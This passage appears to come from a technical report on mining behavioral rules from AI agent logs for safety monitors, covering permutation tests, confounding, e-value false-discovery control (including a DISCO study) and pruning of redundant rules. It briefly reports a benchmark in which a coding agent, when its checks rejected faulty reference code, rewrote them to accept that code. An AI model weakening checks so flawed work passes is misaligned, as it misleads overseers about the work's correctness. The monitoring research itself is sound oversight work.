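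According to Jenkins and colleagues, the PS2 program of Pinxteren and Calders (2021) calculates exact p-values by considering every possible reordering of each sequence, rather than a random sample of them. Suppose that 20 runs each contain one edit and one commit. The edit comes first in half of all reorderings, so if it comes first in 16 of the 20 runs, the p-value is about 0.006. The method requires that no event occur twice in a sequence, which rules out most coding runs. Any test of order also assumes that the log shows the true order, which may not be the case when a log combines timestamps from several computers.

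With enough runs, a test will reject independence for almost any two steps of an agent, because nearly all steps are at least slightly related. Sastry and Unnikrishnan (2018) addressed this problem for recordings of nerve cells in *Conditional probability based significance tests for sequential patterns in multi-neuronal spike trains*. Their null model allows weak dependence. The user sets an upper bound on the probability that one cell fires after another, and a pattern is significant only if it repeats more often than any model within that bound would make likely. A company designing a monitor could similarly test whether the agent opens the build log after more than 80% of failed builds. If it did so after 90 of 100 independent failures, the p-value would be 0.006. That result is probably more useful to an overseer than proof that the two events are dependent.

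### How much structure should a null model keep?

Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato (2025), in *ALICE and the Caterpillar*, argue that null models that preserve more features of the data are usually preferable. Their program, Alice, works like swap randomization, but it allows a swap only if the two runs contain the same number of events or the two events occur in the same number of runs. This preserves the number of run-event pairs for each combination of run size and event frequency. If an agent's rare commands occur mostly in long, exploratory runs, they will still do so after shuffling, whereas ordinary swaps would spread them more evenly. A version for sequences follows the same principle.

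Preti and colleagues compared Alice with ordinary swaps by using each to test whether a dataset contained unusually many frequent combinations of items. On kosarak, a set of 3,000 click records, the result depended on the null model. The p-value was 1.0 with ordinary swaps and 0.00023 with Alice, the smallest value possible with their 4,352 random datasets. On chess positions and grocery purchases, the two models led to the same conclusion, partly because most ordinary swaps in those data already satisfy Alice's restriction.

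A null model that preserves too much of the data's structure leaves nothing to test. Preti and colleagues considered preserving how often each pair of items occurs together, but very few datasets, perhaps only the original, would then satisfy the constraints. Such a model also couldn't test the simple rule "if A occurs, B occurs", because it would preserve the association between A and B.

Alice also doesn't account for tasks. Run size and event frequency don't show whether two events belong to the same kind of work, so the rule about style sheets and images could pass under Alice, just as it would under ordinary swaps.

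### Confounding by task type

A confounder is a third factor that affects how often two events occur together. A confounder alone could explain the p-value of 0.0000534 for Rule 2, which links reading credentials to opening an outbound connection. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 runs were deployment tasks. The table shows two ways to divide the same totals between deployment runs and other runs: 10 runs that read credentials, 50 that opened a connection and 5 that did both.

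| Share of runs with a connection | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, credentials read | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Deployment, no credentials read | 20 of 32 (63%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Other tasks, credentials read | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Other tasks, no credentials read | 25 of 958 (3%) | 44 of 958 (5%) |
| All tasks, credentials read | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All tasks, no credentials read | 45 of 990 (5%) | 45 of 990 (5%) |

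In Case 1 the association disappears within each task type, but in Case 2 it remains strong within deployment tasks. Fisher's test on the combined data cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the last two rows.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test separates them by comparing runs only with others of the same type. For each type, let N be the number of runs, x the number with the condition, n the number with the consequence and a the number with both. If the two events are unrelated within the type, the expected value of a and its variance are

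E = x × n ÷ N

V = x × (N − x) × n × (N − n) ÷ (N² × (N − 1))

The test adds up the differences between a and E over all types, squares the total and divides it by the sum of the variances:

CMH = (sum of (a − E))² ÷ (sum of V)

In Case 1, E is 5 for deployment tasks and 0.05 for the others, so the differences add up to −0.05 and the statistic is 0.002. In Case 2, the values of E are 1.2 and 0.09, and the statistic is 14.9. The usual approximation gives p-values of 0.97 for Case 1 and 0.0001 for Case 2.

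The approximation is poor with so few runs, so a program can instead shuffle the connections among runs of the same type and count how often at least five land in runs that read credentials. The exact one-sided p-values are 0.68 for Case 1 and 0.0014 for Case 2. Even in Case 2, the evidence for Rule 2 is much weaker than it appeared under Fisher's test.

Papaxanthos, Llinares López and colleagues (2016) built this test into a search for combinations of features linked to an outcome. Tarone's correction still works with the test, as long as the program calculates the smallest attainable p-value from the counts within each type.

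A company could treat every task as its own type. This removes all differences between tasks, but a task in which the agent always or never shows the condition has zero variance and drops out. In the example with 50 tasks, the agent unpacked an archive in either all 20 runs of a task or none, so every task would drop out. Evidence for that rule can come only from comparing tasks, and there are too few tasks to provide it.

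Even when all task types remain, the test can miss a rule that holds in one type and reverses in another, because the differences cancel. It also cannot adjust for anything the log does not record, such as task difficulty.

Adjusting for task type also does not correct for an agent that reacts to what it sees. Syed found this problem in operating rooms, where a faster ventilator rate lowers a patient's carbon dioxide but clinicians raise the rate when carbon dioxide is high. Even after the correction with exchanged records, several standard methods reported the effect with the wrong sign. Similarly, if an agent reruns its tests mainly after something has broken, reruns will be associated with failing the task. A monitor that flagged every rerun would be flagging the agent's attempts to fix the problem.

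### Changes to the agent after mining

All of these methods rearrange or divide runs that the company has already collected. If developers then change the model, the prompt or the tools, the rules still describe the old version of the agent. Suppose the agent listed the project folder at the start of 99% of its runs, and an update now supplies the list automatically. The rule was true of the old agent, and held-out runs from before the update would have confirmed it, but a monitor that enforces it will raise an alert in almost every new run.

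An update during the collection period is easier to handle. If the log records the version, the company can treat each version as a separate type in the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. The company needs new runs if the update comes after that period.

Checking an existing rule takes far fewer runs than finding one. Suppose the company runs the updated agent once on each of 20 different tasks and sends any rule with at least two exceptions to a reviewer. If a rule that used to hold in 99% of runs now holds in 80%, this check will catch the change 93% of the time. If nothing has changed, it will flag the rule 1.7% of the time, or about five rules in a list of 300. Rules about rare conditions, such as reading credentials, again need specially chosen tasks.

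## What changes when a language model proposes the rules?

A correction for multiple testing depends on how many candidate rules a search considered. For a template search, this number can be calculated, such as 12,480 for 40 event types and eight templates. But when a language model reads runs and writes down the regularities it finds, nobody can count the alternatives, because it could have written almost any sentence about the runs. The rules it considers also depend on the data it has already read. After ten runs with failed builds, for example, it may look for rules about failed builds in the next ten.

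A language model may also wrongly generalize from one striking example. *AdaT²* (2026), a method for testing conversational agents, generalizes from single examples on purpose. A language model reads one recorded conversation at a time and turns the agent's replies into general statements, for instance about all reservations instead of the one under discussion. This is reasonable for testing because the next step is to write tests aimed at each statement. If a monitor enforced the statements directly, its rules would be based on single conversations.

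### How often a model's findings are false

In November 2026, Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often language models report patterns that aren't there. They define a behavior through a null hypothesis, which states that the model under study (the target) does not have the behavior. In one example, the null hypothesis is that the target writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarize a famous novel. Rejecting the null hypothesis counts as a discovery. One long summary is hardly evidence against it, but 32 out of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.003.

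A second model, the discovery agent, looks for behaviors by sending queries to the target. The study had two text tasks and three image tasks.

| Task | What the discovery agent looks for | Discovery agent | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Count | Dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 900 |
| Hedging | Topics on which the target avoids hedging words | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 600 |
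| Cats | Prompts that produce cats of one color unusually often | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |
| Handedness | Activities that produce mostly right-handed people | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |
| Symmetry | Half-drawn patterns that the target mirrors well or badly | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |

One behavior that held up was that prompts about gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts about aggressive ones.

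The researchers first tried five existing methods, none of which uses a statistical test. They then checked each reported behavior with a statistical test on 100 new queries. A false hypothesis should get a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates how many of the reported behaviors are false. For example, if three of eight reported behaviors have p-values above 0.5, the estimated false share is six of eight, or 75%.

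| Method | How it works | FDR, text | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the target to describe its own behavior | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | Spreads queries evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | Covers fewer categories, with several answers per query | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes edge cases in response to earlier answers | 45% | 51% |
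| Investigator agent | Logs every answer and uses the log to plan queries and write hypotheses | 27% | 53% |

Madras and colleagues summarize these false discovery rates as roughly 40% to 95%. Rates for single tasks ranged from 8% to 100% and depended on the discovery agent. On Word Count, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the investigator agent had a rate of 19% with Gemini and 45% with Claude. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both more than a year old by then, so newer models may do better.

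Some of the false claims seem to be based on a few chance failures. In further Symmetry tests on another image model, the investigator agent claimed that the model correctly completes half-hidden Chinese characters less than 90% of the time. When this was checked, the model completed 95 of 100 correctly. A model with a true success rate of 95% fails at least twice in ten attempts about 9% of the time. If a discovery agent tried ten examples from each of the task's 22 pattern categories, about two categories would have at least two failures by chance, and the agent would probably write about those.

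The study does not estimate how many rules mined from agent logs are false. Madras and colleagues could run new queries on the target at any time, and the target answered single prompts instead of working through long tasks with tools.

### E-values and the eBH rule

Madras and colleagues control the share of false discoveries with e-values, an alternative to p-values in which large numbers are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. The gambler cannot expect to gain if the hypothesis is true, so a balance of $50 is fairly strong evidence against the hypothesis.

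A program can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. For κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ √p, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that a decreasing function is a valid conversion if and only if its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is at most 1. The average of this one is exactly 1.

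Converting a p-value to an e-value loses information. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), essentially the only way to convert an e-value back into a p-value for any hypothesis is to take 1 ÷ E. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, which converts back to a p-value of 0.02.

E-values are useful because a program can multiply them as evidence arrives, as long as each is valid given what came before. If three successive batches of new data each have a p-value of 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 5, the product is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The program can stop at any time, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping when it is low produces false discoveries.

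The eBH rule works like the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, except that it sorts K e-values from largest to smallest, and the e-value at rank k meets its threshold if it is at least K ÷ (α × k). In this invented example, K is 10, α is 10% and κ is 0.5. The five p-values not shown are all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | e-value | eBH threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 79 | 100 | 0.01 |
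| 2 | 0.00016 | 40 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 35 | 33 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 10 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 20 | 0.05 |

Only the third e-value meets its threshold, so eBH accepts the first three hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five.

In return for this loss, eBH gives a stronger guarantee. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, prove that it keeps the FDR at or below α however the e-values depend on each other. If eBH accepts k hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K ÷ (α × k). An accepted false hypothesis with e-value E adds 1/k to the false share, and 1/k is at most α × E ÷ K. Since the e-value of a false hypothesis averages at most 1, each adds at most α ÷ K on average, and K hypotheses together add at most α. Averages can be added even when the hypotheses overlap, so the guarantee holds when a language model proposes the same idea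 in several wordings.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR is often far below the permitted level, which reduces power. Madras and colleagues recover some of that power with a "boosted" version, which multiplies each e-value by a factor of at least 1.

### Half the queries to propose, half to test

The simplest way to use eBH is as a wrapper around an existing method. The discovery agent uses half the queries to look for behaviors and returns a list of hypotheses, whose maximum length is set in advance. The program divides the other half among these hypotheses, tests each one on new answers, converts the p-values to e-values and applies eBH.

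This removes the problem that we can't count the candidates. Like Webb's holdout method, it has to correct only for the hypotheses that reach the test, so it doesn't matter how many others the model considered.

With a permitted FDR of 10%, the wrapper reduced the estimated FDR on text tasks to 2% or less for all five methods. On image tasks, the estimated FDR was 7% to 19%, with self-report the highest. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses there were too vague to test properly, which no correction can fix. The wrapper also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, because each hypothesis must pass a strict test and only half the queries remain for finding hypotheses.

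### How DISCO works

The wrapper also requires the company to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the company allows for 30 and the search tests only 10, every eBH threshold is three times as high as it would be with a maximum of 10. Using the actual number instead isn't safe, because it can depend on the results. If a search stopped proposing hypotheses whenever a false one scored well by chance, the count would be low, and the threshold therefore lenient, when a false discovery was likely.

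Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) so that the actual number is safe to use. It works in rounds:

1. A language model with a cleared memory picks a hypothesis that is still open or writes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before any queries exist.
3. A separate model call writes 20 to 50 queries without seeing earlier answers.
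4. The target answers. The program calculates a p-value, converts it into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
5. The program freezes the hypothesis if its total has reached 50 or it has had three rounds. It also abandons the hypothesis if the total falls below 0.99.
6. When the queries run out, the program applies eBH to all the totals, using the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

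In the standard version, the model in step 1 receives only the bin each total falls into (weak, moderate or strong), not the exact total or the target's answers. The exact total of a false hypothesis can therefore affect how many other hypotheses the search tries only through its bin. Freezing limits how often a false hypothesis can succeed by chance.

The proof needs two more assumptions. The p-values of false hypotheses must follow a known distribution, and the target must answer each query without being affected by earlier ones. With only two bins, above and below the freezing level, the guarantee is then

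FDR ≤ α × A + M × H

where A is the average total of a false hypothesis that stays below the freezing level, H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches that level, and M is the maximum number of hypotheses. For a permitted FDR of 5%, a freezing level of 200, κ = 0.5 and at most 30 hypotheses, the bound is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 5.2%. For a freezing level of 50 and κ = 0.2, it is 12%. In the main experiments the researchers used a version calculated after the search, which holds only if no false hypothesis has reached the freezing level. They put the risk of that at about 3% on average.

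DISCO found 7.11 verified behaviors per text search and 6.92 per image search. The closest comparison method, which also works iteratively but fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance, found 4.39 and 4.11. Both methods had an estimated FDR of 1% or less. DISCO showed no such gain on Symmetry, where both methods found only about one behavior per search.

These averages combine the standard version with one that shows the model the exact totals and summaries of the answers but has a weaker guarantee. On text tasks, the standard version found 8.94 verified behaviors and the fully informed version found 5.28. On images, the two were nearly equal. Hiding the answers from the model therefore did little harm in these tasks, and the stronger guarantee may have more than offset any loss.

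### Applying these methods to stored runs

An overseer who has only a log cannot run the agent another 30 times whenever a rule looks interesting. Madras and colleagues likewise distinguish their problem, which is limited by a query budget, from the analysis of a fixed dataset. With only a fixed log, most of DISCO's assumptions fail or become doubtful.

| Assumption | With stored runs | Partial replacement |
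|---|---|---|
| Each round brings new answers, unaffected by earlier ones | Fails, because the runs are fixed and runs of one task resemble each other | Set whole tasks aside before the model reads anything, and count each run only once per rule |
| The model sees only bins | Fails if the model has read the runs that will test its rules | Show it only the other runs |
| False hypotheses have p-values with a known distribution | Doubtful, because near-copies distort p-values and Fisher's test on few runs can give only a few different values | Shuffle whole tasks to estimate p-values |
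| Hypotheses freeze at a set level or after a set number of rounds | Can hold, because the program enforces it | None needed, but rare conditions may run out of runs first |

Madras and colleagues also derive a bound for valid p-values whose exact distribution is unknown. The bound is α plus the maximum number of hypotheses divided by the freezing level. With a maximum of 30 hypotheses and a freezing level of 50, the second term adds 60 percentage points, so the freezing level would have to be in the thousands to make that term small.

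A held-out set can replace the second half of the wrapper, but eBH may not be the best test to use on it. Suppose a model reads half the runs and proposes 20 rules. One is Rule 2, which links credentials reads to outbound connections, and it gets a p-value of about 0.001 on the held-out half. With κ = 0.5 its e-value is about 15.5, so at an FDR of 10% eBH would accept Rule 2 only if at least 12 other rules had e-values that high. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept it even if no other rule passed, and so would the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which also allows any dependence. E-values become more useful when runs keep arriving, because a company can multiply in the e-value from each month's new runs as long as it hasn't changed the agent.

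Existing tools often do not fully separate proposing hypotheses from testing them. In *Insights Generator*, "scout" agents propose hypotheses from a small sample of runs, and "investigator" agents test each one on the whole collection, which includes that sample. Excluding the sample from the test would not fully solve this, because every scout also receives summary statistics for the whole collection, including notable correlations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) warns against breaking the "firewall" between generating and testing hypotheses.

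One way to protect the stored data is to hide it from the model that proposes the tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for scientific datasets, mostly in biology and the social sciences. Its agent receives a hypothesis and designs a series of tests after seeing only the names and descriptions of the tables and columns. The program then multiplies the resulting e-values. On shuffled data, where every hypothesis was false, the system accepted 8% to 10% of them at a permitted rate of 10%. Fisher's older method of combining p-values accepted 17% to 31%.

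The guarantee still depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system accepted 23% of the false hypotheses on one benchmark and 78% on another. The system also tests one hypothesis at a time and does not control the false discovery rate across a list of hypotheses. For agent runs, one could similarly propose rules from the tool definitions alone. This would leave every run available for testing but miss habits that nobody could guess from the tools.

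Carlson instead fixes the set of candidates in advance, so they can be counted. A pretrained program marks which of about 10,000 concepts appear in each text, and a statistical procedure tests all of them. A language model then describes in words only the concepts that passed. These descriptions can still be misleading, so a separate check scores them on held-out texts. Carlson developed this method for economic data such as open-ended survey answers.

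In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) work directly with stored agent runs and also fix the list of predicates before looking at the data. They use the same runs to learn the rules and to set the monitor's alarm level. This requires that old and new runs be interchangeable within each class (those that needed intervention and those that did not), and that replacing any single run barely change the result. Their guarantee limits how often the monitor stops a run unnecessarily, not how many of its rules are false. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor intervened in 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention.

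### Incidental details that become requirements

Even a rule that holds in every available run may describe a detail that doesn't matter. Language models seem prone to this mistake when they write checks from an example. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written requirement, a code repository and a reference implementation, meaning code that was supposed to meet the requirement. The agents had to write checks that accept any code meeting the requirement and reject code that violates it, and were told to follow the requirement, not the reference code.

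The researchers tested the checks on a correct implementation, a faulty one that violated the requirement, and correct alternatives that differed only where the requirement allows. Even with correct reference code, the checks rejected at least one correct implementation in 15% to 27% of the 291 tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then used the faulty implementation as the reference on 100 of these tasks.

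| Agent | Rejected the correct implementation, correct reference shown | Same, faulty reference shown |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 31% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 41% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 0% | 12% |

Checks by Claude Opus 5 also caught the violation in only 33% of tasks with the faulty reference, down from 66%. When its checks rejected the reference code, the model usually treated the checks as wrong and often ended up with checks that accepted the faulty code.

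These agents wrote checks for software from a single example, so the percentages don't apply to rules mined from many agent runs. But the same mistake would be easy to make with runs. If every successful run in a sample happens to edit the configuration file before the source code, a model could turn that order into a requirement. Held-out runs of the same kind would follow the same order and seem to confirm the rule. To catch the error, a company needs runs that succeed in a different way, as the correct alternatives did for the software checks.

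### When a model's judgment helps

A language model can also avoid many false rules by using the meaning of events to skip pairs that have no plausible connection, whereas a template search pairs every event with every other. In the software comparison by Arvan and colleagues, Oca's language model produced a much smaller share of false properties than Daikon's templates. When used as tests, Oca's properties exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4.

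When a larger share of the proposed rules are real, a smaller share of those that pass a later test are false. With 200 real rules among 12,480 template candidates, 79% of the accepted rules were false. If a model instead proposes 100 rules and half are real, the same test, with a 0.05 threshold and 80% power, accepts 40 real rules and 2.5 false ones on average, so 6% of the accepted rules are false.

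The results of Madras and colleagues fit this reasoning. They also tried a method that tests in rounds but doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. Its estimated FDR was only about 1% on the text and image tasks, but it exceeded the permitted FDR in an artificial experiment where real behaviors were rare.

Plausible proposals still need data to support them, though. Self-report, which relies entirely on the target model's account of itself, had the highest FDR of the five methods on text tasks. On the Symmetry task, one image model's self-report led to the claim that it fails more than 10% of the time on complex patterns and dark backgrounds. In the check, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

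## How are redundant rules recognized and removed?

Testing rules on new runs removes flukes but not redundant rules, because a restatement of a true rule is also true. A list with no false discoveries can therefore still consist mostly of redundant rules. There are four kinds of redundancy, and they need different tests. The examples are again for a coding agent.

| Kind of redundancy | Example | Test |
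|---|---|---|
| Two conditions match the same runs | "If the agent commits, it pushes" and "if the agent stages changes, it pushes", when it stages and commits in exactly the same runs | Compare the runs that each condition matches |
| Other rules imply the rule | "The agent never edits a file before it has listed the project folder", when another rule requires every run to start with that listing | Automata or a logic solver |
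| An added condition changes nothing | "If the agent edits a configuration file on a Monday, it restarts a server", when the day makes no difference | A significance test of the added condition |
| No run can break the rule | "If the agent edits a file and runs the tests, it edits a file" | A logic solver |

Statistical tests won't catch a rule that no run can break. The example in the table has a confidence of 100% and, in most large collections, a tiny p-value.

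### Conditions that match the same runs

Suppose the agent commits in 300 runs and stages changes in the same 300. The conditions "commits", "stages changes" and "commits and stages changes" then match the same runs, so rules that differ only in which of these conditions they use have the same counts. Hämäläinen and Webb note that all commonly used measures give such rules the same value, so scores can't be used to choose between them.

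Data miners use closed patterns to handle groups of patterns that match the same runs. A pattern is closed if adding any other event would make it match fewer runs. If the same runs stage changes and commit, "commits" isn't closed, because adding staging leaves its matches unchanged, but "stages changes and commits" can be. The shortest patterns in a group are called minimal generators, and in this example they are "stages changes" and "commits". A search can test one pattern per group, which also leaves fewer candidates to correct for.

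A minimal generator is usually the better condition for a monitor, because in a small collection different patterns often match the same runs by chance. Suppose the agent reads credentials in ten runs and opens a README file in 95% of all runs, and the two events are unrelated. There is a 60% chance that the agent opens the README in all ten runs. If it does, the closed pattern includes both events, and a monitor using that pattern would miss a later run in which the agent reads credentials without opening the README.

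### Rules that other rules imply

A program can check whether some rules imply another without using any data. For ordering rules, it can use finite automata. An automaton is a diagram of states in which each event of a run moves a marker from one state to another, and it accepts the run if the marker ends in a permitted state. For the rule "the agent never commits before it has run the tests", the marker starts at "untested". Running the tests moves it to "tested", where it stays, while committing first moves it to a state that isn't permitted and that it can't leave.

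*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard results behind the check. Every such rule has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the rule. A program can combine several automata into a product, which accepts exactly the runs that satisfy all the rules. To check a new rule, the program adds its automaton to the product. If the product accepts the same runs as before, the new rule is redundant. If it no longer accepts any run, the new rule contradicts the others.

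Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving inconsistencies and redundancies in declarative process models*, used this check to clean up rules mined from business logs. Their program sorts the rules by priority, for instance by support, and compares each rule with those it has already kept. The order can hide a redundancy. Suppose the sorted list contains these rules:

1. After an edit, tests follow.
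2. After an edit, a commit follows.
3. After tests, a commit follows.

Rules 1 and 3 together imply rule 2, but the program checks rule 2 before it processes rule 3, so it keeps all three. An optional second pass compares each remaining rule with all the others and would remove rule 2.

Di Ciccio and colleagues removed between 25% and 90% of the rules in two passes over rule sets from six business logs. One of the logs covers 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch bank. A mining program found 306 rules in it after its own simpler pruning. Di Ciccio and colleagues then removed 174 as redundant and 2 as contradictory in about nine seconds, which left 130.

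The rules could contradict each other because the mining program accepted rules with only 75% support, and different parts of the log can support incompatible rules. In one case, one rule required a step to occur, another required a second step to come directly after it, and a third forbade the second step from coming directly after the first. A monitor that enforced all three would raise an alert on every run.

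Removing an implied rule never changes which runs follow all the rules, but it can discard information if the rules have exceptions. Suppose rules 1 and 3 together imply rule 2. If 90% of runs follow rule 1 and 90% follow rule 3, we can conclude only that at least 80% follow rule 2, even if the true figure is 99%.

### Conditions that add nothing

A longer rule can score very well even if its extra condition is useless, because it keeps the association of the shorter rule it extends. In the invented data, the agent edits a configuration file in 200 of 1,000 runs. Suppose it restarts a server in 120 of those runs and in 80 of the other 800, and that 50 of the runs with an edit took place on a Monday.

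| Runs with a configuration edit | Restarts a server | Does not restart one | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 31 | 19 | 50 | 62% |
| Other days | 89 | 61 | 150 | 59% |
| All days | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |

Nearly all the evidence for the rule about Monday edits comes from the edit rather than the day. The rule looks strong because the agent restarts a server in only 20% of all runs. Fisher's test of the whole condition gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for a billion candidates.

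A rule is productive if each part of its condition raises the confidence, and Webb's version of Fisher's test checks whether the increase is statistically significant. To test "Monday", a program looks only at the 200 runs with a configuration edit. The p-value is the chance that at least 31 of the 120 restarts would fall on a Monday if the day made no difference:

p = sum of C(120, k) × C(80, 50 − k) ÷ C(200, 50) for k = 31 to 50 ≈ 0.44

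The difference between 60% and 62% is therefore not evidence that the day matters. The program should drop "Monday" and keep the general rule about configuration edits.

The test doesn't show that the day is irrelevant, either. The p-value would have been below 0.05 only if the agent had restarted a server in at least 36 of the 50 Monday runs, or 72%. If the true rates were 62% on Mondays and 59.3% on other days, the company would need roughly 11,000 runs with a configuration edit for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would be of very little use to a monitor.

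In *Filtered-top-k Association Discovery*, Webb measured how often mined rules fail this kind of test on Covtype, a dataset about forest land. Webb searched half of the records for the 10,000 rules with the highest lift, then tested those rules on the other half. Testing each rule's conditions together rejected 3,120 rules, while testing whether every condition contributed rejected 9,512. One rule that passed had 48 rejected variants, each with an irrelevant condition added. In the variant that Webb prints, the extra condition lowered the confidence from 10.6% to 8.5%, but the lift was still 420. Some of the 9,512 rules may have had useful conditions that were too rare to confirm in half the data.

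Even when a narrower rule is a significant improvement, which rule to keep depends on the purpose, as with the sweet apples. In an example from Hämäläinen and Webb, an outcome occurs in 50 of 100 records. A general condition covers 60 records, including all 50 with the outcome, and a narrower one covers 30 records, all with the outcome. The narrower rule raises the confidence from 83% to 100%, with a p-value of 0.0004, so it is productive. But it misses 20 of the 50 outcomes, and a test that also takes this into account rejects it in favor of the general rule.

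### Reporting sets of events

Productive rules can still repeat each other, because one association can produce many rules. According to Webb, four linked items can yield as many as 28 rules. Webb lists 21 rules from a mushroom dataset that all come from a single set of four features. Reporting only the set is shorter, and searching for sets instead of rules leaves fewer candidates to correct for.

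The set must be more than a strongly linked pair with an unrelated event added. *Self-sufficient itemsets* (2010) therefore looks for sets whose frequency can't be explained by that of their subsets or supersets. Hämäläinen and Webb list three requirements, which would work as follows for an agent:

- The set is productive, so every way of splitting it in two gives positively associated parts. "Commits, pushes, Monday" fails if the day has nothing to do with committing and pushing together.
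- No event in the set is a certain consequence of others in it. If every push opens a network connection, "pushes, connects, updates the issue tracker" adds nothing to "pushes, updates the issue tracker".
- No larger set accounts for it. Suppose the agent restarts a server only when it has edited a configuration file, passed the tests and received approval. "Edits, restarts" is then misleading, because an edit alone never leads to a restart. If the program leaves out the runs with both passed tests and approval, the association disappears, so it drops the pair and keeps the full set.

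Checking every split and every larger set takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Discovery of the Most Interesting Associations* (Webb and Vreeken, 2014) presented the first efficient algorithm for these checks. Sets help a reviewer learn how an agent behaves, but a monitor still needs rules because a set has no direction or order.

### Autogram

*Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (Hè, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Autogram, which combines a logic solver with a held-out test. Autogram mines rules about traffic in computer networks, not about agents. One such rule is that the traffic leaving a router should roughly equal the sum of the traffic on its outgoing links.

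A language model reads the names and descriptions of the traffic counters, but not the measurements. It writes a grammar that specifies which counters a rule may compare and how the rule may combine them. A program then lists every rule that the grammar allows, so the number of candidates is known.

Next, the program screens the candidates with Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The screening amounts to three questions:

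- Can any measurements break the rule? If not, it is trivial.
- Can any measurements satisfy the rule? If not, it contradicts itself.
- Can any measurements satisfy a simpler accepted rule and break this one? If not, the simpler rule implies it.

The program then tests the remaining candidates on data. Measurements are noisy, so it uses 70% of the network snapshots to set a tolerance for each rule, capped at 5%. On the other 30%, it counts how often the rule holds within that tolerance. It accepts a rule only if the Wilson lower bound on this share is at least 0.62. For a rule that holds in a share q of n held-out snapshots, the bound is

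L = (q + z² ÷ 2n − z × √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

with z = 1.645. A rule that holds in 70 of 100 snapshots has a bound of 0.62 and just passes. One that holds in 7 of 10 has a bound of 0.44 and fails. Finally, the program merges rearrangements of the same rule and drops weaker versions of accepted ones.

| Network | Candidates | Left after screening | Accepted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
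| Abilene (public data) | 6,332 | 3,923 | 116 |
| GEANT (public data) | 2,972 | 1,595 | 101 |
| Large production network | 2,972 | 1,595 | 41 |

Screening, which also limits complexity, removed 38% of the candidates on Abilene and 46% on the other two networks. The last column reflects both the data test and the final merging, but Hè and colleagues don't report how many rules each step removed.

A network operator inspected the 41 rules from the production network and found none spurious. With so few rules, that result is still compatible with a false share of up to 7%. The lists from the public data include a few incidental inequalities. The earlier tool NetNomos produced 1,645 rules on GEANT, of which 946 were vacuous and only 27 matched known invariants.

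A threshold of 0.62 would protect much less against chance in agent runs than it does with network counters. Unrelated network counters agree within 5% only a few percent of the time, so chance would almost never produce a share of 62%, even with 100,000 candidates. But a rule about an agent can hold 90% of the time merely because its consequence occurs in 90% of all runs. A rule without exceptions would also pass after only five held-out cases. A company could copy the solver and the held-out test, but it would have to compare how often each rule holds with how often its consequence occurs across all runs.

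### When to keep overlapping rules

Aggressive pruning can remove an exception. Suppose that 20 of the 200 configuration edits only change a sample file in the documentation, and the agent never restarts a server in those runs. A single rule about all configuration edits would hide this. Webb's test would keep the exception if the search also included rules ending in "it does not restart a server". That consequence occurs in all 20 of these runs and in 40% of all runs with a configuration edit, which gives a p-value of about 0.000000002. An exception with this much evidence should stay, even if it makes the list longer.

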